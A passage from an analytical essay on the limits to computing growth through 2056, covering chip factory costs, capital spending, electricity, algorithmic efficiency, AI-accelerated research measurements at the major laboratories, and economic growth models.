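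Critics object to the way Bloom and colleagues measure an idea. Guzey, Rischel and colleagues (2021), in *Issues with Bloom et al's "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?"*, note that the number of transistors added to a chip each year was over a million times larger in 2014 than in 1971. If each idea adds a fixed number of transistors, instead of a fixed percentage, research became 64,000 times more productive. Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on Bloom and colleagues' paper, similarly argues that chips had become about 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, so it is hardly surprising that doubling their density again takes 25 times as many people.

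This is a good objection to the paper's title but not to its use here, because a forecast of steady exponential growth needs a fixed percentage gain every year. Bloom and colleagues concede that "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title. Clancy, in *Innovation gets (mostly) harder*, adds that people have grown used to the percentage rate.

Guzey and colleagues also argue that adjustments could eliminate the 18-fold increase. They start from the 8-fold estimate and halve it because semiconductor research now covers solar cells, sensors and other products. They then divide by four, which leaves no increase, on the assumption that the most talented engineers have moved into software. Both adjustments are guesses, and Guzey and colleagues think it extremely unlikely that the effort behind each doubling stayed constant. Clancy calculates that research would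 be as productive as ever only if the share of it aimed at density had fallen from 100 per cent to about 5 per cent.

A newer paper, *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026), challenges the view that ideas are getting harder to find. It followed US firms for 45 years and found that patents per unit of research spending rose, but firms' average growth fell after adjusting for patenting. The study covers the whole economy, so it cannot show what happened in chips. If the same pattern holds there, engineers find ideas as easily as before but get less growth for their money, and a doubling still costs more.

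### What a chip factory costs

Moore had a second law, which he credited to the Intel board member Arthur Rock. Under this law, the cost of building a chip factory doubles every four years (Conversable Economist, *Semiconductors, Moore's Law and Rock's Law*, 2025). Around 1970 a factory cost about $4 million, or $31 million in 2024 dollars, according to SemiWiki. The consultancy IBS estimates that a factory for the newest generation, 2nm, costs about $28 billion (Tom's Hardware, *Firm predicts it will cost $28 billion to build a 2nm fab*). A 3nm factory of similar capacity, one generation older, cost about $20 billion.

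These figures imply that the cost of a leading factory doubles every 4.3 years, close to Rock's law, or every 5.6 years after inflation. At the slower rate, a leading factory would cost about $1.1 trillion in 2056, in today's money.

A more expensive factory can still make cheaper transistors if it makes enough of them. IBS expected the cost of processing one wafer, the silicon disc from which manufacturers cut chips, to rise by 50 per cent to about $30,000. Transistors would then get cheaper only if more than one and a half times as many fit on each wafer. Imec's roadmap to 2038 shows transistor density rising by about 10 per cent a year. If factory costs keep rising by 40 per cent per generation, and generations come three years apart, the factory cost per wafer rises by about 12 per cent a year. At those rates, shrinking transistors would no longer make them cheaper. This estimate is rough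 because it extrapolates from a single increase in factory costs, but it suggests that future price cuts would have to come from better chip design, longer-lasting equipment or lower profit margins.

Rising costs have also reduced the number of chip manufacturers. Most chip designers gave up their own factories and now hire *foundries*, which make chips for many customers and so can keep an expensive factory busy. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, took 70.2 per cent of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2025, according to Design & Reuse. SemiAnalysis' *Clash of the Foundries* lists three other companies competing to make the most advanced chips: Samsung, Intel and Rapidus, a newcomer backed by the Japanese government. It suggests rising costs could force either Samsung or Intel to drop out.

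### Do cheaper chips pay for the next ones?

Optimists reply that costs can rise indefinitely as long as revenue rises with them. Cheaper computing creates new uses, which bring in customers, who pay for the next factory. TSMC's current finances support this argument. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged* (2026) reports that the company expects to invest $60–64 billion in 2026 and still keeps about two-thirds of its revenue after the direct costs of production. It normally invests 30–50 per cent of its revenue. Shanghai Metals Market's *TSMC Q3 Profit Surges 69%, Beating Expectations Amid Rising AI Investment Concerns* reports that TSMC is building and equipping about 20 factories at once, up from four or five in the past.

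For the cycle to continue, customers' purchases of compute have to grow faster than its price falls. That has recently happened with AI chips, and spending on them has grown by about 68 per cent a year. Falling prices may not be the only cause, because the success of ChatGPT would have raised demand even if prices had not fallen. Even if they are, customers can increase spending this quickly only while computing takes a small share of their income.

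### The spending ceiling

*Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) adds up the plans of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft and finds that they expect to invest $720–740 billion in 2026. They spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84 per cent more than a year earlier. The research firm TrendForce expects nine cloud companies, including Oracle and four Chinese firms, to spend $957 billion in 2026 and more than $1.5 trillion in 2027, according to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*.

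If world output is about $120 trillion a year, spending of $957 billion is 0.8 per cent of it. The table below shows how many times that spending can double before it reaches a given share of today's output, and the first year it would do so at the recent rate for AI chips and at a much slower one.

| Share of world output | Spending per year | Doublings left | Year reached at 68% growth | Year reached at 20% growth |
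|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $1.2 trillion | 0.3 | 2027 | 2028 |
| 10 per cent | $12 trillion | 3.6 | 2031 | 2040 |
| 100 per cent | $120 trillion | 7.0 | 2036 | 2053 |

The starting figure includes buildings and equipment unrelated to AI, and leaves out many smaller buyers. Halving it would add only one doubling to each row. If the world economy grew by 3 per cent a year, the last date in the 68 per cent column would be less than a year later. All investment, including houses and railways, is only about a quarter of world output, so the practical ceiling is well below the last row.

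Computing capacity cannot keep growing by a factor of 2.5 a year until 2056. Over thirty years, that rate would multiply capacity by 870 billion. If price-performance kept improving by 49 per cent a year, it would account for a factor of 157,000. Spending would have to grow by the remaining factor of 5.5 million, to about 44,000 times today's world output.

Raising spending from 0.8 to 10 per cent of economic output would multiply annual purchases by 12.5. This is the same increase as about six years of progress in price-performance at 49 per cent a year, but it can happen only once. After that, capacity sold could grow only as fast as price-performance and the economy combined, about 53 per cent a year on these figures.

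### Borrowed money

The cloud companies could run out of willing lenders long before the size of the world economy limits their spending. An equity research firm expects the four largest to invest $1.8 trillion through 2028, about $600 billion more than their businesses will generate in cash (Saxena, 2026, *Capex to Consume Nearly All Hyperscaler Operating Cash Flow in 2026*). The spending forecast looks low because they plan to spend over $700 billion in 2026 alone, so the gap could be larger unless their cash flow grows too.

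Shareholders are nervous too. In July 2026 Google's parent company, Alphabet, raised the upper end of its planned investment for the year from $190 billion to $205 billion, and its shares fell 7 per cent the next day, according to Mint's *The AI spending boom is outrunning Wall Street estimates* (2026). The analyst Suwat Sinsadok wrote that Alphabet was asking investors to back the spending before they could see any return from it.

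Some experts are less worried. The finance professor Jessica Wachter, also quoted by Mint, argues that the revenue growth of Anthropic and OpenAI proves people will pay for these services, and that building data centres is about as risky as investing in shares generally. The historian John Turner describes a "useful bubble", in which investors lose money but society keeps the infrastructure, as happened with nineteenth-century railways.

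The railway comparison fits buildings and power lines better than chips. A railway can carry trains for decades, but Ho and colleagues assumed that an AI chip would run for only five years. A financial crash would also hurt chip factories. In The Straits Times' *Taiwan chip giant TSMC says net profit hit record in third quarter* (2026), the analyst Zavier Wong says a spending slowdown by the biggest buyers would quickly affect chip makers. TSMC pays for new processes out of current sales, so a long slump in orders would both reduce the number of chips sold and delay the next generation.

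### Electricity

Computing capacity can grow by using more electricity or by doing more calculations per joule. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (Sharma, 2026) cites International Energy Agency estimates that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2024. In the agency's main projection, demand grows 15 per cent a year to about 945 TWh in 2030.

That projection is hard to reconcile with the recent growth in AI chips. If capacity grows 2.5-fold a year and efficiency improves by 40 per cent a year, the power those chips use has to grow by 79 per cent a year. Sharma puts AI's share of data-centre computing in 2024 at between 5 and 30 per cent. At that growth rate, AI alone would use between 670 and 4,000 TWh in 2030. Even the lower figure would take the total past 945 TWh, because other computing already used about 390 TWh in 2024. Either capacity growth slows before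 2030 or demand goes well beyond the official projection.

A lack of power is already delaying some construction. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Says Computing's Easy Gains Are Ending* (2026) reports that the largest cloud companies are adding capacity faster than the grid can power it.

In his paper, Sharma asks how much computing a civilisation could support at each level of energy use. His 2035 forecast covers the largest *training run*, the long calculation that produces an AI model. A leading run in 2026 takes about 3 × 10^26 operations and, on his assumptions, 83 gigawatt-hours of electricity. If the size of these runs keeps growing by 3.5 times a year, the largest in 2035 will need 80,000 times as many operations. Sharma expects this increase to come from using 100 to 1,000 times as much energy about 100 times as efficiently.

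A 100-fold gain in nine years requires efficiency to improve by 67 per cent a year, which is faster than the average for any long period since 1946. At the 40 per cent a year that Rahman found for AI chips, efficiency would rise only 21-fold, and energy use would have to rise about 3,900-fold. One training run would then use about 320 TWh, more than three-quarters of what all the world's data centres used in 2024. Elsewhere in the paper, Sharma assumes only a tenfold gain in efficiency for the same scenario, which would raise the figure to about 670 TWh.

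His fastest scenario, tenfold growth a year, would need efficiency to rise at least a millionfold, to near or beyond the Landauer limit. He presents it as a stress test, not a prediction.

Sharma concludes that energy itself is not scarce, since data centres used only about 0.24 per cent of the world's energy in 2024. That leaves plenty of room to grow, but not enough for AI capacity to keep multiplying by 2.5 each year for thirty years, which would be an 870 billion-fold increase. Capacity would rise between 18,000-fold and 110,000-fold if data centres took 10 per cent of today's energy supply, AI displaced all other computing in them, and chips gained the 130-fold improvement that Ho and colleagues' ceiling leaves for 16-bit arithmetic.

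### Why 2030 is the usual horizon

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) judge in the *International AI Safety Report* that exponential growth in the inputs to AI is technically feasible until about 2030. The compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. According to their summary, it could grow another 125-fold by 2030 without hitting hard limits in energy, chips or data.

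They expect the largest training runs in 2030 to need 4–16 gigawatts of electricity. They think the United States is building enough power supply, and enough connections between data centres in different regions, to support runs of about 10 gigawatts. They also cite estimates that chip manufacturers could support training runs in 2030 with 100,000 times the compute of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. The present trend requires 10,000 times GPT-4's compute.

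The largest training runs can grow so fast partly because a single company can take a bigger share of the world's chips. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that one company may own 10–40 per cent of the AI chips in data centres at any time. A company that starts with 10 per cent can increase its share at most tenfold, and one with 40 per cent only 2.5-fold, so this source of growth runs out within a few years.

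Experts disagree about what will happen after 2030. Some expect companies to struggle to find enough data, chips, capital and energy for larger training runs, while others think researchers will use those resources more efficiently or find approaches that avoid the shortages. Money is the most immediate uncertainty. A leading training run already costs about $500 million in compute and the next generation could cost $1–10 billion, so investors may cut back if sales disappoint. Bengio and colleagues' forecast to 2030 depends on continued investment, which they do not treat as guaranteed by the evidence.

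### How politics could break the trend

Every input discussed so far depends on trade. According to The Straits Times, every leading AI chip passes through TSMC's factories, and most of those factories are in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. A war or blockade there could stop most production of the world's best chips. Other companies could not replace that production quickly, because a new factory typically takes three to five years to build.

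TSMC is spreading some of its production to the United States. TrendForce's *TSMC's $265B U.S. Bet* (2026) reports that TSMC's Arizona sites should eventually hold about 30 per cent of its capacity for 2nm and later chips, leaving about 70 per cent elsewhere. Building a factory costs four to five times as much in the United States as in Taiwan, but TSMC expects this to lower its gross margin by only 2 to 4 percentage points, which a company this profitable can afford.

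Export controls could also slow progress. Since 2022 the United States has restricted sales to China of the most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Bengio and colleagues list such controls among the barriers that could hold back both the development and the use of AI. The controls immediately make compute scarcer and more expensive in China. They also divide the market that funds each new generation of chips. If China and the United States each have to support their own chip designers, equipment makers and factories, they will duplicate research that takes more people every decade, and each will have fewer customers to pay for it.

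## Could better software and AI-run research make up for slower chips?

Better software needs no new factory or extra electricity, so it could keep improving computing after progress in chips and growth in budgets slow down. A program that gets the same result from a tenth of the calculations helps its user as much as a chip ten times as fast. AI software has lately improved faster than price-performance did in any decade of Nordhaus's record. Whether that can last until 2056 depends on how much waste remains in today's methods and how much of the research AI can take over.

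### Three growth rates multiplied together

*Effective compute* is physical compute multiplied by the gain from more efficient algorithms. If a laboratory doubles its chips and also finds a way to reach the same result with a third of the calculations, its effective compute grows sixfold.

In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind study of how AI might develop, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) estimate the yearly growth of effective compute by multiplying three rates. Each year, compute per dollar grows 1.5-fold, spending on hardware grows 2.5-fold, and better algorithms cut the calculations needed by a factor of three. The product is 11.25, which they round down to ten because every factor is uncertain. Their spending rate is an average over the past decade. With the more recent figures for AI chips, 1.49 for compute per dollar and 1.68 for spending, the product is about 7.5.

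| Factor | Growth per year | Thirty years at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| Compute per dollar | 1.5-fold | 190,000-fold |
| Spending on hardware | 2.5-fold | 870 billion-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3-fold | 200 trillion-fold |

Spending will stop contributing to growth first, because if it kept rising 2.5-fold a year, it would soon exceed the world's output. Hardware could keep improving for longer, until silicon reaches its physical limits.

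Genewein and colleagues estimate that if spending stopped growing, better hardware and algorithms together would still cut the cost of a fixed AI task at least fourfold a year. At a fourfold annual reduction, a task that costs $1 billion in compute today would cost just under $1,000 in ten years.

Software would not have to improve nearly that fast to make up for slower chips. Thirty years at the post-war pace is a 730,000-fold gain. If chips improved by a middling 12,600-fold, software would have to improve by 14 or 15 per cent a year to supply the remaining factor of 58. If cheaper and more efficient chips cut costs only 2,300-fold, software would have to improve by about 21 per cent a year.

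### How researchers measure better algorithms

Researchers measure algorithmic efficiency by fixing a level of performance and counting the calculations that successive programs need to reach it. The longest series for modern AI starts with AlexNet, which set a new standard for recognising pictures in 2012. Genewein and colleagues cite studies in which the compute needed to train a program to AlexNet's score fell about threefold a year. Language models have improved as fast or faster over a shorter period, and one recent estimate is sixfold a year. Most of the improvement came from many small changes, and few breakthroughs were as large as the transformer, the design behind today's language models.

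Those figures are for training. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, measured what it costs to run a finished model. They collected prices from April 2024 to October 2025 and combined them with records of how much text each model read and wrote while taking a test. The tests covered advanced science questions, competition mathematics and the repair of real software. They then fitted the equation

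log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × score + β₂ × time,

with the score on a scale that stretches out the values near 0 and 100 per cent. The coefficient β₂ gives the yearly change in price for a model of the same quality. A value of −1.6 means that the price falls fivefold a year, and −2.3 means tenfold.

Their estimates for the best-value models were in that range. To separate the causes, they looked at open-weight models. Anyone can download and run these, and many companies sell access to the same one, so its price should stay close to the cost of running it. They divided the fall in these prices by the improvement in hardware and got a gain from algorithms of about threefold a year. If hardware contributed 1.3-fold, as Epoch AI's database suggests, the two together explain a fall of about fourfold. Competition and thinner profit margins would have to explain the remaining factor of 1.3 to 2.6, and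 they cannot keep lowering prices once margins are gone.

The rate also depends on which models one counts. When Gundlach and colleagues included models that were not the best value at the time, prices fell nearly half as fast. On the science test, the price of a score in the top band fell 31-fold a year, but in the lowest band it fell only 1.7-fold. Hardware probably accounts for a factor of about 1.3 in that lowest band, which leaves a gain of roughly 30 per cent a year from software and competition. Savings therefore seem to slow sharply once models can do a task easily. Even 30 per cent a year would make up for slower chips if it lasted, but the data cover only eighteen months. For software repair, the data are too sparse to rule out no progress at all.

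Users' bills have not fallen at these rates. The average cost of running the tests stayed level or rose because newer models are larger and write longer chains of reasoning before answering.

### Speed left unused in ordinary software

Most programs have nothing to do with AI, and many waste nearly all of the computer's speed. Leiserson, Thompson and colleagues (2020) showed this in *There's Plenty of Room at the Top* by multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 tables of numbers on an 18-core computer. They began with a few lines of Python, which is easy to write but slow to run, and improved the program step by step.

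| Version | Running time | Speed-up over the first version |
|---|---|---|
| Python | 7 hours | – |
| Java | 40 minutes | 11-fold |
| C | 9 minutes | 47-fold |
| C, using all 18 cores | 70 seconds | 366-fold |
| Work split into blocks that fit in the chip's fast memory | 3.8 seconds | 6,700-fold |
| Several numbers handled per instruction | 1.1 seconds | 23,000-fold |
| Instructions chosen by hand for this processor | 0.41 seconds | 63,000-fold |

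The answer and the machine were the same throughout. At the post-war average rate, price-performance takes about 25 years to improve 63,000-fold.

The gain is available only once, however. The final version ran at 40 per cent of the processor's peak speed, so nobody could make it more than two and a half times faster on that machine. Few programs would gain as much, since multiplying tables splits easily across cores. AI companies already use highly tuned code for this multiplication, so they have little such waste left to remove.

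Programmers left ordinary software slow because their time cost more than the computer's. AI may change that. Genewein and colleagues mention Bun, a 500,000-line program for running JavaScript that a developer moved from one language to another with AI in under two weeks. The project shows that large rewrites can now be done quickly, but because both languages are fast, it doesn't show how much speed a typical rewrite gains.

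### Can AI speed up its own improvement?

Each doubling of software efficiency requires new ideas, and if AI does the research to find them, better software also supplies more researchers. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, point out that the world's human research effort grows by less than 5 per cent a year. They estimate that the largest training runs grow 4.5-fold a year, that better training algorithms add a further factor of three, and that improvements made after training, such as teaching a model to use tools, add another factor of about three. They argue that once AI can do research as well as people, total research effort will grow at something closer to the AI rate.

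Forethought distinguishes three such loops, in which AI writes better AI software, designs better chips or, with robots, builds more chips. The software loop could be the fastest, because new software runs on existing chips as soon as it is finished.

Suppose a company can run twice as many AI researchers whenever its software becomes twice as efficient. Let A be the software's efficiency, and let r be the number of times A doubles for each doubling of all the research done so far. The percentage growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(1 − 1/r), so the feedback loop between software and research speeds up only if r is greater than 1.

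- If r is 1, growth stays at a constant exponential rate.
- If r is 2, each doubling takes 29 per cent less time than the one before. Starting with a doubling that takes one year, the formula reaches infinity after about three and a half years, so it must fail before then.
- If r is one half, each doubling takes twice as long as the last, and the loop fades out.

So each doubling of research input has to yield at least one doubling of output. Chip research did far better. According to Bloom and colleagues' figures, the number of researchers doubled about four times between 1971 and 2014 while transistor counts doubled about 22 times, so r was about five.

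For AI software, r depends on what counts as research input. Software efficiency has roughly tripled each year. If the input is the number of researchers, and that number has less than tripled each year, r is above 1. But researchers learn which ideas work by training models, and the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year. If compute for experiments grew at the same rate and was the input that mattered, r would be about 0.8.

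The main objection to the feedback argument is that AI can multiply the researchers, but their experiments still need chips. Suppose researchers and experiments matter equally, and the supply of chips is fixed. Doubling the researchers then raises research input by a factor of only 1.4, so r would have to be at least 2 for the loop to sustain itself. Optimists answer that better algorithms also let the same chips run more experiments. That helps more with small trials than with checking whether a method that works on a small model also works on a very large one.

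Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (2026) reports that OpenAI sees compute as a possible limit on faster research, one that could matter more as other obstacles disappear. The company also expects researchers to spend a growing share of their time on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

Feedback loops that run through hardware are slower, because a better chip design takes months to manufacture and new factories take years to build. Genewein and colleagues expect obstacles like these to bend any runaway growth into an S-curve, but say nobody knows when.

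### How much room does software have left?

Forethought estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 12 orders of magnitude. It starts with the human brain, which performs about 10^24 operations in a lifetime of learning. Forethought assumed that GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 operations to train. If an operation in a computer were as useful as one in a brain, software could recover five orders of magnitude. Brains also learn less than they could, since people spend little of their lives in focused study and can share what they learn only through language. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for this, which gives a range of 9 to 15.

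If software improves threefold a year, it would use up 12 orders of magnitude of possible gains in about 25 years, around 2051. But the training figure used in that estimate now looks too high. Sharma puts a leading run in 2026 at about 3 × 10^26 operations, only 300 times the brain's lifetime total. With his figure, the same calculation gives 6.5 to 12.5 orders of magnitude, and the middle of that range would last about 20 years at the same rate. The allowance for the brain's own inefficiency is the largest part of either estimate and the hardest to check.

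Forethought also estimates that building more chips could add five orders of magnitude. It assumes that AI's share of electricity, 0.1 to 0.3 per cent when it wrote, could rise 100-fold, and that solar power on Earth could raise the economy's energy supply about 3,000-fold. With six orders from better chip technology, the total comes to 23. This total ignores every human constraint, and tenfold growth each year would still exhaust it in 23 years. Thirty years would require 30 orders of magnitude, which Forethought reaches only by counting solar power collected in space.

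### What the laboratories have measured

By late 2026, three leading AI companies had published evidence on whether AI was speeding up their research. The most detailed evidence concerns Anthropic and comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. METR's researchers had access to Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026, including results for unreleased models, and tracked an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), the index had risen since October 2025 at 1.9 times its earlier pace (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR judged that the pace had roughly doubled, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have been surprising.

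METR was confident that the simplest alternative explanation, faster growth in training compute, was wrong. It credited about 80 per cent of the present speed-up to the use of AI in research, but called that share very uncertain. In a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR adds that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025. People still direct the work, mostly using AI as an assistant.

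The index covers tasks that a computer or a language model can grade. Associated Press' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* notes that messier work may have improved less. The earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look faster. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the central estimate. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed that AI was speeding up research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much".

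Employees' own estimates were far higher. Users of Anthropic's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. An earlier note by a METR researcher, METR (2026), used a firmer measure, the amount of code Anthropic's staff added per day, which was eight times as high in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Code is only part of research, so the note used standard economic models to estimate the gain in researchers' total output, and every model put it at more than twofold. If coding once took half of a researcher's time, for example, the simplest formula gives 8^0.5, or 2.8. The conversion assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old.

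Google DeepMind, by contrast, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research in its own work, according to *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), the October safety report for its new model. The Russian technology site iXBT gives the figures in *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026). An index built from 92 tests rose by 0.118 points a month after April 2026, against 0.091 before, but this 30 per cent increase was not statistically significant. AI wrote more than three-quarters of the laboratory's production code, yet people still had to correct about 88 per cent of code changes. Argon scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more money and computing power.

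Six weeks later the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, sounded much more confident. Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief* (2026) reports that he credited faster releases and better models to advances in recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps develop its successors. He published no measurements. Xataka's *Gemini 4 ha dado un salto enorme en calidad* adds that he attributed much of the gain to investments made six or seven months earlier and denied any sudden change. His remarks may reflect real progress since the report, but a company defending $205 billion of planned spending would also be expected to make them.

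OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks its agents completed alone rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but only 25 per cent at writing the code that runs finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) notes that more research activity does not by itself prove faster scientific progress.

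OpenAI's figures for progress itself are closer to Google's than to Anthropic's. According to iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's version of Epoch AI's capability index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Epoch AI's own estimate is 14 points a year since late 2024.

| Laboratory | What the index covers | Recent pace against the comparison pace |
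|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benchmark scores, including unreleased models | 1.9 times |
| Google DeepMind | 92 tests of Gemini models | 1.3 times, not statistically significant |
| OpenAI | Internal version of Epoch AI's index | 1.2 times, against Epoch AI's own estimate |

The three indexes differ in their tests, starting dates and comparison periods, so readers cannot use the table to rank the companies. All three measure the ability of AI systems, not effective compute, so a doubled pace on an index does not mean that a calculation or a fixed task gets cheaper twice as fast.

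Some of the acceleration may come from new techniques, which can raise the pace for a few years without any feedback loop. In Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), three of four public measures already showed strong evidence of faster progress by April. The study attributed this to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of its compute. The staff evidently value the agents, but they would give up a smaller share of their compute than of their headcount, which fits the objection that experiments will hold research back. People still supplied most of the key ideas behind the company's latest models, though one specialist said that an agent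 had suggested important ones.

### AI as a chip designer

AI can also help with the hardware, and chip makers have used it for several years. In *A Graph Placement Methodology for Fast Chip Design*, Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues (2021) trained a program at Google to arrange the blocks of a chip, a job that can take engineers months. The program took under six hours, and they judged its layouts as good as human ones or better. Google has used the method, later called AlphaChip, in several generations of its TPU. Shorter wires save energy, and Google reports that in the v6e generation the program placed 25 blocks with wiring 6.2 per cent shorter than in human experts' layouts.

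Other engineers disputed the original result. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) rebuilt the method and found that human experts and an older search technique often did better. Google's team replied that the critics had skipped the program's preliminary training and given it too little computing power.

Nvidia used a similar approach for smaller circuits. Its program PrefixRL designed adders, the circuits that add two numbers, and its best adder took up 25 per cent less area than an equally fast one from a leading commercial design tool. Nvidia put nearly 13,000 AI-designed circuits into the generation of chips that includes the H100.

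AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses Gemini models to write and test programs, found unneeded parts that engineers could remove from an arithmetic circuit for a coming TPU. It also sped up an important piece of Gemini's training code by 23 per cent, as Xataka notes. That code was only a small part of the job, so total training time fell by just 1 per cent, according to Google's developers.

The chip-design gains also shrink when measured across the whole chip. An adder that is 25 per cent smaller saves little if adders cover a small part of the chip, and shorter wires in 25 blocks save only a fraction of the energy those blocks use. To keep up the post-war pace, chips would have to deliver 57 per cent more computing per dollar every year. AI could contribute more by shortening the design work so that companies release new chips more often, but each new design would still have to wait for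 factory capacity.

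## Would that much computing make the world permanently different?

Suppose better chips, better software and larger budgets kept computing growing at its old pace until 2056. Some of the resulting changes would reverse once the growth ended, and only the rest count as permanent here. Computing could change the world permanently in three ways, and each would leave different evidence.

| Kind of change | What it means | What would show it |
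|---|---|---|
| Higher output | People produce more than they would have done, and keep doing so | Output per person rises above its old trend line and stays there, even after growth returns to normal |
| Faster growth | Output keeps rising by a larger percentage every year | Growth stays well above 2 per cent a year for decades |
| Irreversible change | People lose a power or a choice that they cannot win back | Wages make up an ever smaller share of income, or somebody gains control that no election, strike or law can remove |

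Economists call the first two level effects and growth effects, and they are hard to tell apart while they are happening. If automation raised output eightfold once, and the rise took eight years, output would grow by about 30 per cent a year and then stop growing. Spread over fifty years, the same rise would add about 4 per cent a year.

### Why a trillion-fold gain made so little difference

Nordhaus ended his study of computing costs by warning that the enormous growth in computer power had not brought correspondingly large gains in economic welfare. One reason is that people put cheap calculations to less valuable uses. An insurer in 1900 paid clerks only for sums worth their wages, while a modern phone uses billions of calculations to smooth an animation.

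The other reason is that computers were a small part of the economy. Counting software and office equipment, they made up 0.1 per cent of the US capital stock (all its buildings, machines and equipment) in 1945 and 2.3 per cent in 2000. Computers improved by 45 per cent in each of those years. Suppose an economy produces $1 million a year and a third of that income goes to the owners of capital. At the 1945 share, about $333 of it comes from computers, so the improvement is worth about $150, or 0.015 per cent of output. At the 2000 share, the same improvement is worth about $3,450, or 0.35 per cent of output.

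On this reasoning, even a 730,000-fold gain by 2056 would leave output only about 11 per cent higher than if computers had stopped improving. The middle projection for AI chips, 12,600-fold, would leave it about 8 per cent higher. For the larger gain to double output, computers would have to make up about 15 per cent of all capital. These figures are somewhat low because computers wear out fast and so must earn more per dollar than buildings do. They also assume that computers keep the same share of income as they get cheaper.

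The size of a price fall poorly predicts its effects. Nordhaus notes that electricity became cheaper relative to wages by 6 per cent a year in its first half-century, compared with 47 per cent a year for computing after the war. Over that half-century electricity became only about 20 times cheaper, yet it transformed factories and cities.

Income per person in the United States has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years, a period that brought electricity, antibiotics, the transistor and the internet. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an essay on this record by the Stanford economist Charles Jones. The computing power on an ordinary desk is now about 100 million times that of the best machines of the early 1970s, but productivity has risen far less. Growth might have slowed without computers, in which case they have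 already made output permanently higher.

### The case for a break

An economy that builds more machines without adding workers gets less from each new machine. Output can pay for more machines but not for more people, so growth in income per person depends on new ideas. If machines could do nearly all the work, this limit would disappear, because the economy could use its output to add labor as well as equipment.

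*Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether this could produce "explosive" growth, defined as world output rising by more than 30 per cent in a year. In its first model, output depends on ideas as well as machines. Suppose doubling the machines doubles output. Doubling research effort would eventually raise productivity by about a quarter, based on Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the whole US economy. Doubling both then multiplies output by 2.5, so the next doubling comes sooner and growth keeps accelerating. Growth would still accelerate as long as doubling the machines raised output by more than 60 per cent.

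Their second model leaves out new ideas altogether and treats AI systems as extra workers. Growth exceeds 30 per cent a year if a digital worker costs less than

$150,000 × s^(10/7),

where s is the share of output that the economy invests. Erdil and Besiroglu took a common estimate that the brain does about 10^15 operations a second and priced that much computing at about $15,000. The economy would then have to invest about 20 per cent of its output, a normal rate for a Western country. A higher estimate for the brain, 10^16 operations, raises the cost to $150,000, and the economy would have to invest everything.

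A dollar now buys about 2.5 times as much AI computing as it did in 2023. This lowers the two costs to $6,000 and $60,000, and the investment needed to about 11 and 53 per cent. The tenfold uncertainty about the brain therefore still matters more than three years of progress in chips.

The calculation assumes software that uses computing as well as a brain does. It also leaves out robots, and an industrial welding robot cost about $100,000 in the mid-2010s. Buying hardware on this scale would also raise its price. Erdil and Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that all the world's computers could run at most 100 million simulated workers, fewer than the 165 million people in the US labour force.

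They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth at about even by 2100, but warn against confidence in that figure because it extends economic models far beyond the conditions economists have tested. Even China, which had the fastest growth on record, sustained only about 10 per cent a year, with a peak of about 15 per cent, and it was copying technology that richer countries already had.

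Nordhaus (2021), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, looked for early signs of such a break in US data. Whether one occurs depends on how easily firms can substitute computing for other inputs. If they can do so easily, they should spend a growing share of their money on computing as its price falls, capital's share of income should climb, and productivity growth should speed up. Most of his tests came out negative. Where the data did lean towards a break, he calculated that it was about a century away. His data predate modern language models, and a technology that can replace workers across the board might affect the economy differently from earlier computers.

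### Tasks that stay slow

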